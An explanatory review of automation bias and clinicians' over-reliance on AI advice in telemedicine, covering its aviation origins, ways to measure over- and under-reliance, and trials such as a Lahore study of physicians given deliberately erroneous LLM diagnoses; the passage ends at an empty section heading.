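# Reducing clinicians' over-reliance on AI advice in telemedicine: interventions and how to test them

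## What is automation bias, and what might remote care change about it?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice, or the absence of a warning, without checking it enough against other evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, and it has since become a concern in medicine, where many clinicians use decision support, which is software that gives advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis or a drug warning. The clinician who reads the advice is the usual safeguard against errors in it, and automation bias is one way that safeguard fails.

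Telemedicine is care at a distance, by message, photograph, telephone or video. Some of the AI advice used in telemedicine now comes from large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can write answers, summaries and diagnoses. Clinicians who work remotely usually have less evidence to check that advice against, because they cannot examine the patient in person, but they may also have more time to think about it. It is not yet clear which of these differences matters more.

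### From the cockpit to the clinic

The aviation industry and its regulators automated flight systems largely to reduce human error, but the automation brought new errors. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied these errors in pilots who flew test scenarios in cockpits with computer displays. They described automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This heuristic, or mental shortcut, is mostly sensible because the computer is usually right and checking takes effort, but it causes problems when the computer is wrong.

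In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on this work, Skitka distinguished two errors that result from automation bias. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem that the automated aid did not report. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's recommendation without verifying it, or even though other information contradicts it. Both can occur in medicine. A doctor makes an omission error if they prescribe an antibiotic that interacts with the patient's blood thinner because no warning appeared. A doctor makes a commission error if they accept an AI's suggestion of a strained calf muscle when the patient has also written about swelling and a long flight, which suggest a possible blood clot.

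One of Skitka's experiments shows how strong the effect can be even when people know the aid can make mistakes. In a simulated flying task, eighty undergraduates tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and that the other instruments were always accurate.

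Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though gauges or a map in front of them contradicted it. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions.

The students in this experiment underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 81 or 82 per cent when it was actually 94, so low trust by itself did not protect them from the bias. The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, against about 84 for the group without it. An intervention that simply led people to ignore the aid would therefore have made them worse at the task. The participants were students pressing buttons, so the results don't show how often doctors would make the same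 mistakes.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias and automation complacency overlap. Earlier work had treated the first as a flaw in decision making and the second as a separate failure to monitor a system that seems to run well. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that both depend on where people direct their attention, which in turn depends on the person, the situation and the system. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) apply this account to healthcare and describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness", in which a clinician sees the software get case after case right and gradually pays less attention to it.

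Alberdi (2009) made a good argument against relying too heavily on complacency to explain errors with computer support. Complacency often seems the natural explanation, Alberdi argued, when the real cause is how people decide under uncertainty, and the cause can differ from one case to the next. For example, a doctor might study a blurred photograph of a rash for several minutes, be unable to choose between two diagnoses, and let the AI's suggestion decide. If the suggestion is wrong, the patient gets the wrong treatment, but it would be odd to call the doctor careless. Skitka made a related distinction between people who never look for other information and people who see it and discount it. A prompt to "check the record" could help the first group but would probably do little for the second.

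Definitions of automation bias vary somewhat. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tie automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice, whereas Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias covers both. Clinical writers have also adopted the broader definition. For example, in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) uses the term for both following incorrect AI advice and failing to act because the AI gave no prompt.

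Over-reliance is a narrower idea and easier to measure. It means following wrong AI advice, most clearly in cases the clinician would have got right alone. For example, a dermatologist over-relies if she would have sent a changing mole for biopsy but reassures the patient because the AI wrongly labels it "benign". Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice in a case the clinician gets wrong alone, as when a dermatologist who thinks a mole is harmless dismisses a correct warning of melanoma. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, so any measure of it needs to establish what the clinician would have decided unaided.

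Under-reliance on AI deserves more attention than it usually gets. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (2025) contrasts automation bias with "technology bias", a resistance to new tools that comes from fear or from pressure to conform. In an interview study of cancer-care staff, *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026), a few participants had noticed colleagues who found it easier to click and move on than to verify a result. Participants also described clinicians who resisted an algorithm even when it worked. The same clinic can have both problems, and reducing one may well make the other worse.

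### Where AI advice enters remote care

Forms of telemedicine differ in what a clinician can see and hear, and so in what the clinician can use to check AI advice.

| Form of care | What the clinician has to go on | Where AI advice can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The patient's written words and the medical record; further questions are possible but the answers take time | A summary or urgency label when the message arrives; a drafted reply |
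| Store-and-forward (a clinician reads images and notes later) | A photograph or scan, usually with a short history | A suggested diagnosis beside the image; a drafted report |
| Telephone | A live voice, including breathlessness or hesitation, but no picture | Questions to the patient before the call; prompts on the clinician's screen during it; a drafted note or message afterwards |
| Video | Voice and picture, often with a glimpse of the home, but no touch | As for telephone, with the prompts on or near the screen that shows the patient |

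The timing of advice matters as much as the medium. A clinician who sees a prompt during a live call can still ask the patient another question. When the advice is a drafted reply, the clinician can only edit or send it. In AI intake, an AI system questions the patient and summarises the answers before a clinician is involved. This influences the clinician even earlier, because the system's questions determine what the clinician later reads.

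In the most automated arrangement, the AI conducts the whole visit and a clinician signs it off. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of this at Google with actors who played patients. Their system interviews the patient by text chat, and a second AI component screens each reply so that the patient receives no individual diagnosis or treatment advice at that stage. After the interview, the system writes a clinical note covering what the patient reported, any objective findings, an assessment with possible diagnoses, and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reviews the interview transcript, the note and the drafted message side by side on one screen. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

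A physician using that screen could make either of the errors that Skitka described, approving a wrong diagnosis or failing to notice that something is missing. In one real output that Vedadi and colleagues reproduce, the note did not say that the patient's next steps might require hospital care. A physician who took the note as complete would have had no cue to consider hospital care.

### What distance might change

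A brief search found no study of whether the same clinicians rely more on the same AI advice in remote visits than in person, though one may exist. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, bases its main findings on nine studies of subjects such as mammography, colonoscopy and sepsis prediction. None of the nine compares remote with in-person care. The ideas that follow are therefore hypotheses, some much more plausible than others.

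Remote care might affect automation bias most obviously by removing the physical examination. A doctor who presses on an abdomen and finds it rigid has strong grounds to reject an AI's suggestion of indigestion. Over the telephone, the doctor lacks that evidence and has less reason to reject the wrong suggestion. But without the examination, the doctor may also get the case wrong without the AI, and then the error does not count as over-reliance in the strict sense. Remote care could therefore lead to more patients receiving wrong advice while measured over-reliance stays the same or even falls. It could also make clinicians more cautious, since they know what they cannot see and can ask the patient to come in.

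A case summary that comes from the same system as the advice is probably a more serious worry. Skitka's students could always check the aid against gauges that worked independently of it. In AI intake, much of that independence disappears. The system of Vedadi and colleagues first writes its account of the patient's symptoms and then derives the diagnosis from it, so an early mistake can produce a note and a diagnosis that agree with each other. The physician can use the transcript to catch a symptom that the note misreports, but not one that the AI never asked about. Examiners had listed ten "red flag" symptoms for each case, and the system covered 64.2 per cent of them. Both groups of clinicians who did the same intake covered fewer, and later models may do better than this one from 2025. So AI intake might give the physician a fuller history on average and still make the remaining gaps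 harder to notice.

*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) also raises the possibility that a fluent explanation makes advice more credible even when the reasoning is weak. That concern arose in education and may apply less to physicians, since medical training may teach them, to some extent, to discount polished writing.

High volume is another reason for concern. A clinician with a long queue of messages or photographs has little time for each, and accepting the drafted answer is the quickest way to get through them. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports considerable concern in the literature that time pressure and heavy workload increase over-reliance, especially on systems whose reasoning the user cannot inspect. Discussing productivity, Janhonen and colleagues say that vendors sell a tool as decision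 support, but busy practitioners use it as a substitute for deciding. This seems likely enough, but it is a hypothesis about workload rather than remote care itself, since a crowded emergency department would have the same problem while a remote clinic with short queues might not.

Remote clinicians often work alone, with no colleague nearby to ask for a second opinion. Aviation research gives some reason to doubt that a colleague would help much. Skitka tested whether a second crew member prevents automation bias, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider literature that the bias affects teams as well as individuals. A colleague who reads the same AI summary is hardly an independent check. A remote service could instead have the colleague see the patient or the photograph first, without the AI's opinion, which might make the check independent.

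Van Zyl warns that psychologists who use AI during sessions must divide their attention between the client, the screen and the AI's prompts, and may miss cues. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about attention, a clinician who is busy reading prompts should also be worse at checking them. It is hard to guess whether video makes this worse than in a consulting room. On a video call, the prompts and the patient's face can share one screen, so the clinician need not look away, but the two then compete directly for attention. Van Zyl's paper is a commentary that draws heavily on other fields, and it does not measure these effects.

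Remote care might, however, give clinicians more time to check. A doctor reading a message or looking at a photograph has no patient sitting in front of them, so they can go over it again, consult the record, look something up or write back with a question. Vedadi and colleagues found that oversight of their system took about 40 per cent less physician time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study. A clinic could use the time saved for more careful review. It could equally well use it to see more patients, in which case the added workload would leave clinicians with no extra time to check.

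Existing experiments also apply better to some forms of remote care than to others. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) notes that the controlled evidence it summarises on automation bias in imaging comes from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology, with no comparable experiment on live ultrasound scanning. Store-and-forward care looks fairly similar to those experiments, because in both a clinician studies a fixed image next to an AI's opinion, but a telephone or video call is much less similar.

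### Why several disciplines are involved

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) look for the causes of automation bias in the user, the technical design and the organisation. No single profession knows all three well. If an AI drafts a reply telling a patient with new chest tightness to rest and call again next week, and the clinician sends it, the causes could lie in any of the three.

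Clinical experts have to establish that the draft was wrong, how dangerous it was, and what a competent clinician could have known from the message alone. Human factors engineers, who study how people work with equipment, would look at the conditions, such as how many messages were waiting, whether the clinician had opened the record, and how often earlier drafts had been fine. A cognitive psychologist would ask whether the clinician overlooked the words "chest tightness" or noticed them and deferred to the draft anyway, because these errors need different remedies.

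Studies of automation bias need statisticians because a single bad reply is very weak evidence that AI advice misled the clinician, who might have written the same thing unaided. To separate the effect of the advice from ordinary error, a study needs a comparison with unaided judgement and enough cases of wrong advice to analyse. It also has to account for the fact that decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar.

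Interface designers decide what appears next to an AI's draft note, and therefore how much work it takes to check the note. Vedadi and colleagues interviewed ten outpatient physicians for an hour each before settling the layout of their review screen. The physicians asked for the original transcript as well as the AI's note, so the screen shows both and a reader can compare them without opening another window.

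## How can over-reliance be measured?

To measure over-reliance in a case, a researcher has to know what the clinician would have decided alone, what the AI advised, what the clinician decided in the end, and which answer was right. The right answer can be hard to establish in remote care. If a doctor judges a rash from a photograph, the rash may clear up before anyone examines it in person. Researchers can use old cases with a known outcome or ask several specialists to agree on an answer, but any mistakes in that answer carry over into the measures below.

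### Sorting cases by who was right

An invented example shows how the main measures work. A remote clinic handles 1,000 consultations, and in each one the clinician must decide whether the patient needs an in-person visit. The AI is right in 900 consultations, and the clinicians alone would be right in 700. The AI's mistakes are independent of the clinicians', so it is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not the clinician alone would be.

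| Clinician's first judgement | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 630 | 70 |
| Wrong | 270 | 30 |

Clinicians can over-rely only in the 70 consultations where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. The over-reliance rate is the share of those 70 in which the final answer is wrong. They can under-rely only in the 270 consultations where they were initially wrong and the AI was right, and the under-reliance rate is the share of those with a wrong final answer.

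Suppose that clinicians give up a right answer in 40 of the 70 consultations and reject right advice in 81 of the 270. Suppose also that they keep the shared answer in the other 660, where they and the AI agree. The over-reliance rate is then 57 per cent and the under-reliance rate is 30 per cent. The clinic ends up with 630 + 30 + 189 = 849 right answers. This is much better than the clinicians' 700, but the clinic would have done even better by following the AI every time.

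*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two groups but counts successes instead of failures. Its "relative AI reliance" is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when the person was wrong and the AI right. In the invented clinic, this is 189 of 270 cases, or 70 per cent. Its "relative self-reliance" is how often a person keeps their own answer when they were right and the AI wrong, which here is 30 of 70 cases, or 43 per cent. Each measure is 100 per cent minus the matching error rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which deals with AI that makes systematic errors, sorts decisions in the same way.

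Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because the final answer can't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. They also argue that it matters ethically whether wrong advice led a competent person into a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used a broader definition, counting any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had already reached the same wrong answer. By that definition, the clinic's over-reliance rate is 70 of 100, because it includes the 30 consultations where both the clinician and the AI were wrong.

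In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used another denominator, the total number of judgements made with AI advice. They asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. They reported an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent (38 of 560 judgements). But the 560 include judgements where the AI was right and nobody could have over-relied on it, so the strict rate must be higher. By the same method, the invented clinic's rate would be 4 per cent (40 of 1,000). The same behaviour can therefore be reported as 4, 57 or 70 per cent, and anyone comparing two papers should check the denominators.

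The example's assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because a blurred photograph makes a case harder for both the clinician and the AI. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, including dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and laypeople's attempts to spot faked videos. They took the cases where one person disagreed with the AI and looked at what a second person decided without any advice. The second person was right in 71 per cent of these cases when the AI was right, but in only 47 per cent when the AI was wrong. This suggests that the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

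If the clinician and the AI were both wrong in 60 of the clinic's consultations instead of 30, with their overall accuracy unchanged, over-reliance could occur in only 40 consultations. The strict rate excludes the 60 patients for whom both were wrong. Missing evidence probably makes shared mistakes more common in remote care, so studies of it should report how many occurred.

### Why a study has to report both errors

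Now suppose the clinic introduces an intervention, perhaps a prompt to look for reasons why the AI might be wrong.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 40 of 70 (57%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |
| Under-reliance | 81 of 270 (30%) | 108 of 270 (40%) |
| Right final answers | 849 | 842 |

The intervention halved over-reliance, but it caused 27 errors while preventing 20, so seven more patients now get the wrong answer. Reporting only over-reliance would hide this increase. Under-reliance rose by only ten percentage points, but it can occur whenever the AI is right, and the AI is right almost four times as often as it is wrong.

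The intervention might still be worth having. Patients are better off overall if the errors it prevents are on average more than 1.35 times (27 divided by 20) as harmful as the errors it causes. This could easily be the case if it stops clinicians from telling people with heart attacks to stay at home but causes some unnecessary visits. The errors it causes can also be the more dangerous ones, because accepting a false alarm is over-reliance and dismissing a correct warning is under-reliance. Researchers should therefore split both rates by what the AI advised, as well as by whether the advice was right.

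Many studies don't report enough to calculate these measures. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance separately, but only eight did so for under-reliance. Some of the others reported Schemmer and colleagues' two measures, which contain the same information.

A single combined score can also hide over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations had a similar effect on acceptance whether the advice was right or wrong, so the higher score is not evidence that participants became better at telling right advice from wrong.

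### Telling good advice from bad

An intervention can change how well clinicians distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice, how willing they are to accept advice in general, or both. Signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates these two effects. Berger and colleagues apply it to cases where the person and the AI disagree. In these cases, the hit rate is the share of correct advice that people follow, and the false alarm rate is the share of incorrect advice they follow. In the clinic's case, the hit rate equals relative AI reliance, and the false alarm rate equals the over-reliance rate.

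Two numbers then describe the clinician:

- Discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- Response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. If clinicians accept right and wrong advice equally often, d′ is zero. A negative c means they accept advice readily, and a positive c means they are reluctant to accept it.

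In the invented clinic, the intervention raises d′ from 0.34 to 0.82 and c from −0.35 to 0.16. The clinicians became better at telling good advice from bad but still got fewer answers right, because they also became more reluctant to follow an AI that is right in 79 per cent of the cases where they disagree with it. If d′ had risen and c had stayed the same, about 876 final answers would have been right. A designer would therefore have good reason to keep the intervention and look for a way to make clinicians less reluctant to follow the AI.

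People in experiments are often too reluctant to take advice. In the data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in only 34 per cent of the cases where it was right, and rejected its answer in 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. But most participants were laypeople, and the tasks included judging hotel reviews and news headlines, so the balance between accepting and rejecting advice might be very different in telemedicine.

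The formulas for these measures assume that the evidence for right and wrong advice follows two bell curves of equal width. They also fail for a clinician who accepts all or none of the wrong advice, which will happen often if each clinician sees only a few cases with wrong advice.

Researchers disagree about what "appropriate" reliance should mean, and *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes the term as poorly defined in the literature. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu and colleagues object to the common definition, under which people should accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They argue that this definition mixes up the difficulty of knowing how often the AI is right with that of deciding well in a particular case. They define reliance as how often a person chooses the AI's answer when they disagree, and compare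 it with what an ideal decision-maker would do with the same information.

The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. The clinicians in the example follow the AI in 229 of 340 disagreements, or 67 per cent. If nothing in the consultations showed which of the AI's answers were wrong, an ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in all 340. The clinicians would then be under-relying on the AI by Guo and colleagues' definition, even though their strict over-reliance rate is 57 per cent.

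Guo and colleagues also divide the loss into two parts. Suppose the consultations did contain enough information to identify every piece of wrong advice. An ideal decision-maker would get 970 answers right, failing only where both the clinician and the AI were wrong. If limited to following the AI 229 times, as the clinicians did, the same decision-maker would get 929 right. So the clinicians lose 41 right answers by following the AI too seldom and another 80 by following it in the wrong cases. After the intervention, they lose 88 and 40 respectively. These losses lead to the same conclusion as d′ and c, but they are expressed in numbers of patients, which a clinic's managers will probably find easier to use. The method can also give more weight to more harmful errors.

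### When the advice is a number

Some AI advice is a number, such as the chance that a patient has a blood clot, and a clinician can move part of the way towards it. The usual measure is:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a doctor puts the chance of a clot at 20 per cent, the AI puts it at 60 and the doctor settles on 30, the weight of advice is 10 divided by 40, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, 1 means the doctor adopted it completely, and a negative value means the doctor moved away from it.

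Measuring how far a clinician's estimate moves can pick up changes that a right-or-wrong measure misses. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the proportion of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. A pathologist who moved from a correct 60 per cent to 30 per cent because of a bad AI estimate would count as unaffected, since both figures are above 25.

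The formula is undefined when the clinician's first estimate equals the AI's advice. When the two are close, a small change in the clinician's estimate can produce a large weight. For example, a doctor who goes from 50 to 56 after seeing advice of 52 has a weight of 3. Some researchers cut off values below 0 and above 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this may hide the true size of the effect.

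Rosbach and colleagues used another version, which divides how far the person moved by that distance plus the distance remaining between their final answer and the advice. It always falls between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved towards the advice or away from it. A doctor who starts at 20, sees advice of 60 and moves down to 10 has an ordinary weight of −0.25. Rosbach and colleagues' version gives 0.17, as if the doctor had moved slightly towards the advice.

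On this second version, the pathology specialists averaged 0.51. Moving halfway towards good advice usually improves an estimate, so this average alone isn't evidence of over-reliance. Researchers need to look separately at advice that was further from the truth than the clinician's own estimate. Rosbach and colleagues did this and found that the specialists gave poorer advice less weight but still moved towards it.

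### The trouble with agreement rates

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. A remote service can calculate it from its ordinary records, for example by counting how many AI-drafted replies clinicians send unchanged. The calculation doesn't require the clinician's judgement before seeing the advice or the correct answer to the case, so it can't show whether the advice clinicians accepted was right.

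In the invented clinic before the intervention, 889 of the 1,000 final decisions match the AI's advice, but 660 of those would have matched even if the clinicians had never seen it. The agreement rate would also rise if the clinic received easier cases or the vendor improved the AI, even if clinicians checked the advice just as carefully as before.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which people change their answer to match the AI. This excludes the 660 cases of initial agreement and leaves 229 switches out of 340, but it still mixes good switches with bad ones. If the clinicians had made all 229 switches when the AI was right, the clinic would have had 929 right answers. If they had accepted all 70 pieces of wrong advice and made the other 159 switches when the AI was right, it would have had 789. The agreement rate and the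 switch fraction would be the same either way.

A very high agreement rate can still be a useful warning. If an AI is right in 90 per cent of cases and a clinician agrees with it in 99 per cent, the clinician must have accepted wrong advice in at least 9 per cent of cases. But a lower agreement rate doesn't show that clinicians are catching the AI's errors. In the invented clinic, clinicians agree with the AI slightly less often than it is right, yet they still end up with its wrong answer 70 times.

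### Watching what clinicians do

Clinicians' final answers can show that they followed wrong advice, but provide little evidence of why. Records of what clinicians do on screen can help separate Skitka's two groups, people who never look for other information and people who see it but discount it. A clinician who accepted wrong advice without opening the message that contradicted it belongs to the first group.

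Opening a record doesn't prove that the clinician read it, though. The measure also doesn't work when the evidence is already on the screen, as the transcript is in Vedadi and colleagues' system.

Time spent on a case is easy to record but hard to interpret. A dermatologist who accepts a wrong label in eight seconds may have skipped the check, or may have looked properly and thought the case was obvious. The recorded time may also include interruptions, such as a clinician working from home answering the door. Comparisons are more useful than raw times. If clinicians spend no longer on cases with wrong advice than on equally hard cases with right advice, they probably haven't noticed the errors. Less time doesn't always mean less care. The physicians who oversaw Vedadi and colleagues' system saved time partly because they didn't have to conduct an interview.

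When the AI drafts a reply, researchers can count the clinician's edits. The count alone reveals little about over-reliance, because a clinician might rewrite the greeting but miss a wrong dose, or send a draft unchanged because it was good. Edits are more informative when researchers deliberately put mistakes, called seeded errors, into the AI's advice. They can then check whether the clinician removed the errors and whether the clinician made any correct content wrong.

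Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long. It could show whether a doctor examined a photograph before or only after reading the AI's label, which a log of clicks could not. But people can look at something and fail to take it in. Clinicians who know their eyes are being tracked may also check more carefully than usual. Eye tracking is less useful for telephone care, where important evidence may be in the patient's voice.

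### Asking clinicians about trust and workload

Questionnaires are cheap, and Raees and Papangelis found some kind of self-report in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. They conclude that ratings of trust or confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A doctor may distrust a tool but follow it because nothing better is available, or trust it in general but correctly reject its advice about one patient.

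Measuring only trust can miss a change in how much people rely on AI advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to identify fake hotel reviews with an AI's help, and half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI. These explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Average trust hardly differed, at 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them.

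Trust scores are a rough guide to who tends to follow an AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in the AI and more intention to rely on it followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), but these scores explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the advice. They are also a poor guide to whether a person follows the advice at the right times.

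Asking clinicians how many times out of 100 they expect the AI to be right is more useful than asking them to rate their trust from one to seven, because researchers can compare the answer with the AI's real accuracy. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid's accuracy and still followed most of its wrong instructions, so better information about its average accuracy would not have been enough to prevent their over-reliance. Guo and colleagues similarly separate mistaken beliefs about an AI's accuracy from poor use of the information in a case, since the two problems are likely to need different remedies.

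In workload questionnaires, clinicians report demands such as mental effort and time pressure. These questionnaires matter because clinicians may start to click through an intervention that exhausts them, even if it worked well in a short experiment. But they don't show whether anyone checked the advice. A clinician might report a heavy workload because the software is badly designed, or a light one because they have stopped checking.

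### How asking for a first judgement changes the result

The strict measures depend on knowing the clinician's first judgement, and asking for it can change what the clinician does next. A doctor who has just recorded "needs a visit" has had to think about the case before seeing the AI's answer, and may not want to back down. In ordinary practice, the same doctor might see the advice straight away. Over-reliance may therefore be lower, and under-reliance higher, in experiments that ask first than in an ordinary clinic. This decide-first workflow is also a possible remedy for over-reliance, so a study that uses it to measure over-reliance may also reduce it.

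This difficulty affects most of the evidence. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies asked for a first judgement before showing the advice. Only four showed the advice from the start, and some of those used both methods. The difficulty may also help explain why people in Berger and colleagues' data so rarely changed their minds.

Researchers can separate the two judgements in time, as Rosbach and colleagues did with their two-week gap. The clinician is then less likely to remember and defend the earlier answer. But people's estimates vary from day to day even without advice, and their experiment had no group that judged the images twice without the AI. Some of the 38 errors that Rosbach and colleagues attributed to automation bias might therefore have happened anyway.

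Researchers can also assign clinicians at random to see a case with or without the AI. Suppose 70 of 100 clinicians get a case right alone, but only 45 of another 100 get it right when they see wrong advice. Then at least 25 of every 70 clinicians who would have been right alone, or 36 per cent, over-relied on the advice. The true figure could be higher, because some clinicians who would have been wrong alone may have reached the right answer after seeing the advice. This method doesn't change how clinicians normally work, but it can't identify which of them over-relied.

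Comparing separate groups of physicians is probably the best option for AI intake. Once an AI has chosen the questions and written the summary, a physician who reads them can no longer give a truly unaided judgement. Physicians in the comparison group would have to interview patients themselves, so the two groups would differ in what they know about the patient as well as in whether they saw the AI's diagnosis. For messages and photographs, a simpler check is to ask physicians for a first judgement in a random half of the cases and compare their final answers with those in the other half. This shows how much asking for a first judgement changes the final answers.

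## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice?

Researchers have studied this question mostly with written cases and medical images, and none of the main experiments took place in telemedicine. Their results range from about 7 per cent of all judgements to about 80 per cent of cases with wrong advice. Much of that range arises because the studies use different denominators, and some of the highest figures come from experiments that did not measure how clinicians perform without AI.

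### The Lahore trial

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran a randomised trial of LLM advice in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). They gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose the fictitious patients in six written cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. Some took part by video link, but nobody held a remote consultation.

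Each vignette came with a diagnostic recommendation from the LLM ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically important, and a trained doctor should have been able to spot them. The physicians could ignore the recommendations and use their normal reference sources. About 70 per cent of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

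Three physicians graded the answers without knowing whose advice contained errors. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9 per cent in the group with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent in the group with errors. The raw difference was 11.6 points. Adjustment, which usually allows for chance differences between the groups, raised it to 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the diagnosis that physicians thought most likely, the scores were 90.5 and 76.1 per cent, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

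The result for the top diagnosis adds less support than it might seem to. In April 2025, the researchers planned to award at most two points for the top diagnosis (AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify?*, 2025). The entry that MedPath reproduces instead gives 18 points for the best diagnosis and no more than one for each plausible alternative, relevant finding or next step. With those weights, the main score also depends heavily on the top diagnosis.

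The averages cover all six vignettes, but only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the gap on the vignettes with errors was about 28 points, twice the reported figure. About 30 per cent of the physicians never consulted ChatGPT, so the gap among those who did may have been even wider.

It is unclear how much of this gap is over-reliance, because no group worked without AI. Suppose physicians scored 85 per cent on the altered vignettes with right advice and 57 per cent with wrong advice. If they would have scored 85 per cent alone, the wrong advice caused the whole drop. But if they would have scored 57 per cent alone, the wrong advice did no harm, and the whole gap comes from right advice helping the other group. Their score without AI would probably have been somewhere in between, which would mean that wrong advice caused only part of the gap.

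Other trials give conflicting hints about how much of the gap in the Lahore trial was harm from wrong advice. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, an earlier LLM. Those with access had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without. If right advice helped as little in Lahore, most of the gap was harm from wrong advice. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites more recent work suggesting that LLMs may help physicians more when they have had AI training. Everyone in the Lahore trial had, so right advice may have helped them more and accounted for more of the gap.

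The trial had no untrained group either, so it can't show whether the training made physicians less likely to follow wrong advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) later tested a remedy in another randomised trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### Evidence that wrong advice is worse than none

Some experiments did include an unaided comparison, and they suggest that wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate than they would be with no advice. In one that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. The readers' misses were omission errors, since the AI had not recommended anything wrong. The study was small,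 and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

Commission errors follow the same pattern. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a 2023 experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 per cent, below their baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals' accuracy also fell below baseline when the AI was wrong.

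A trial with junior medical students suggests that wrong AI advice can reduce accuracy more than correct advice improves it. Solan (2026) reports in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* that misleading AI explanations made the students less accurate than no explanation, while correct ones produced no significant gain. If the Lahore physicians responded in the same way, nearly all of the gap between the two groups would be due to harm from wrong advice. But physicians know much more than junior students and may find it easier to reject a bad explanation.

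### Mammograms, X-rays and tissue images

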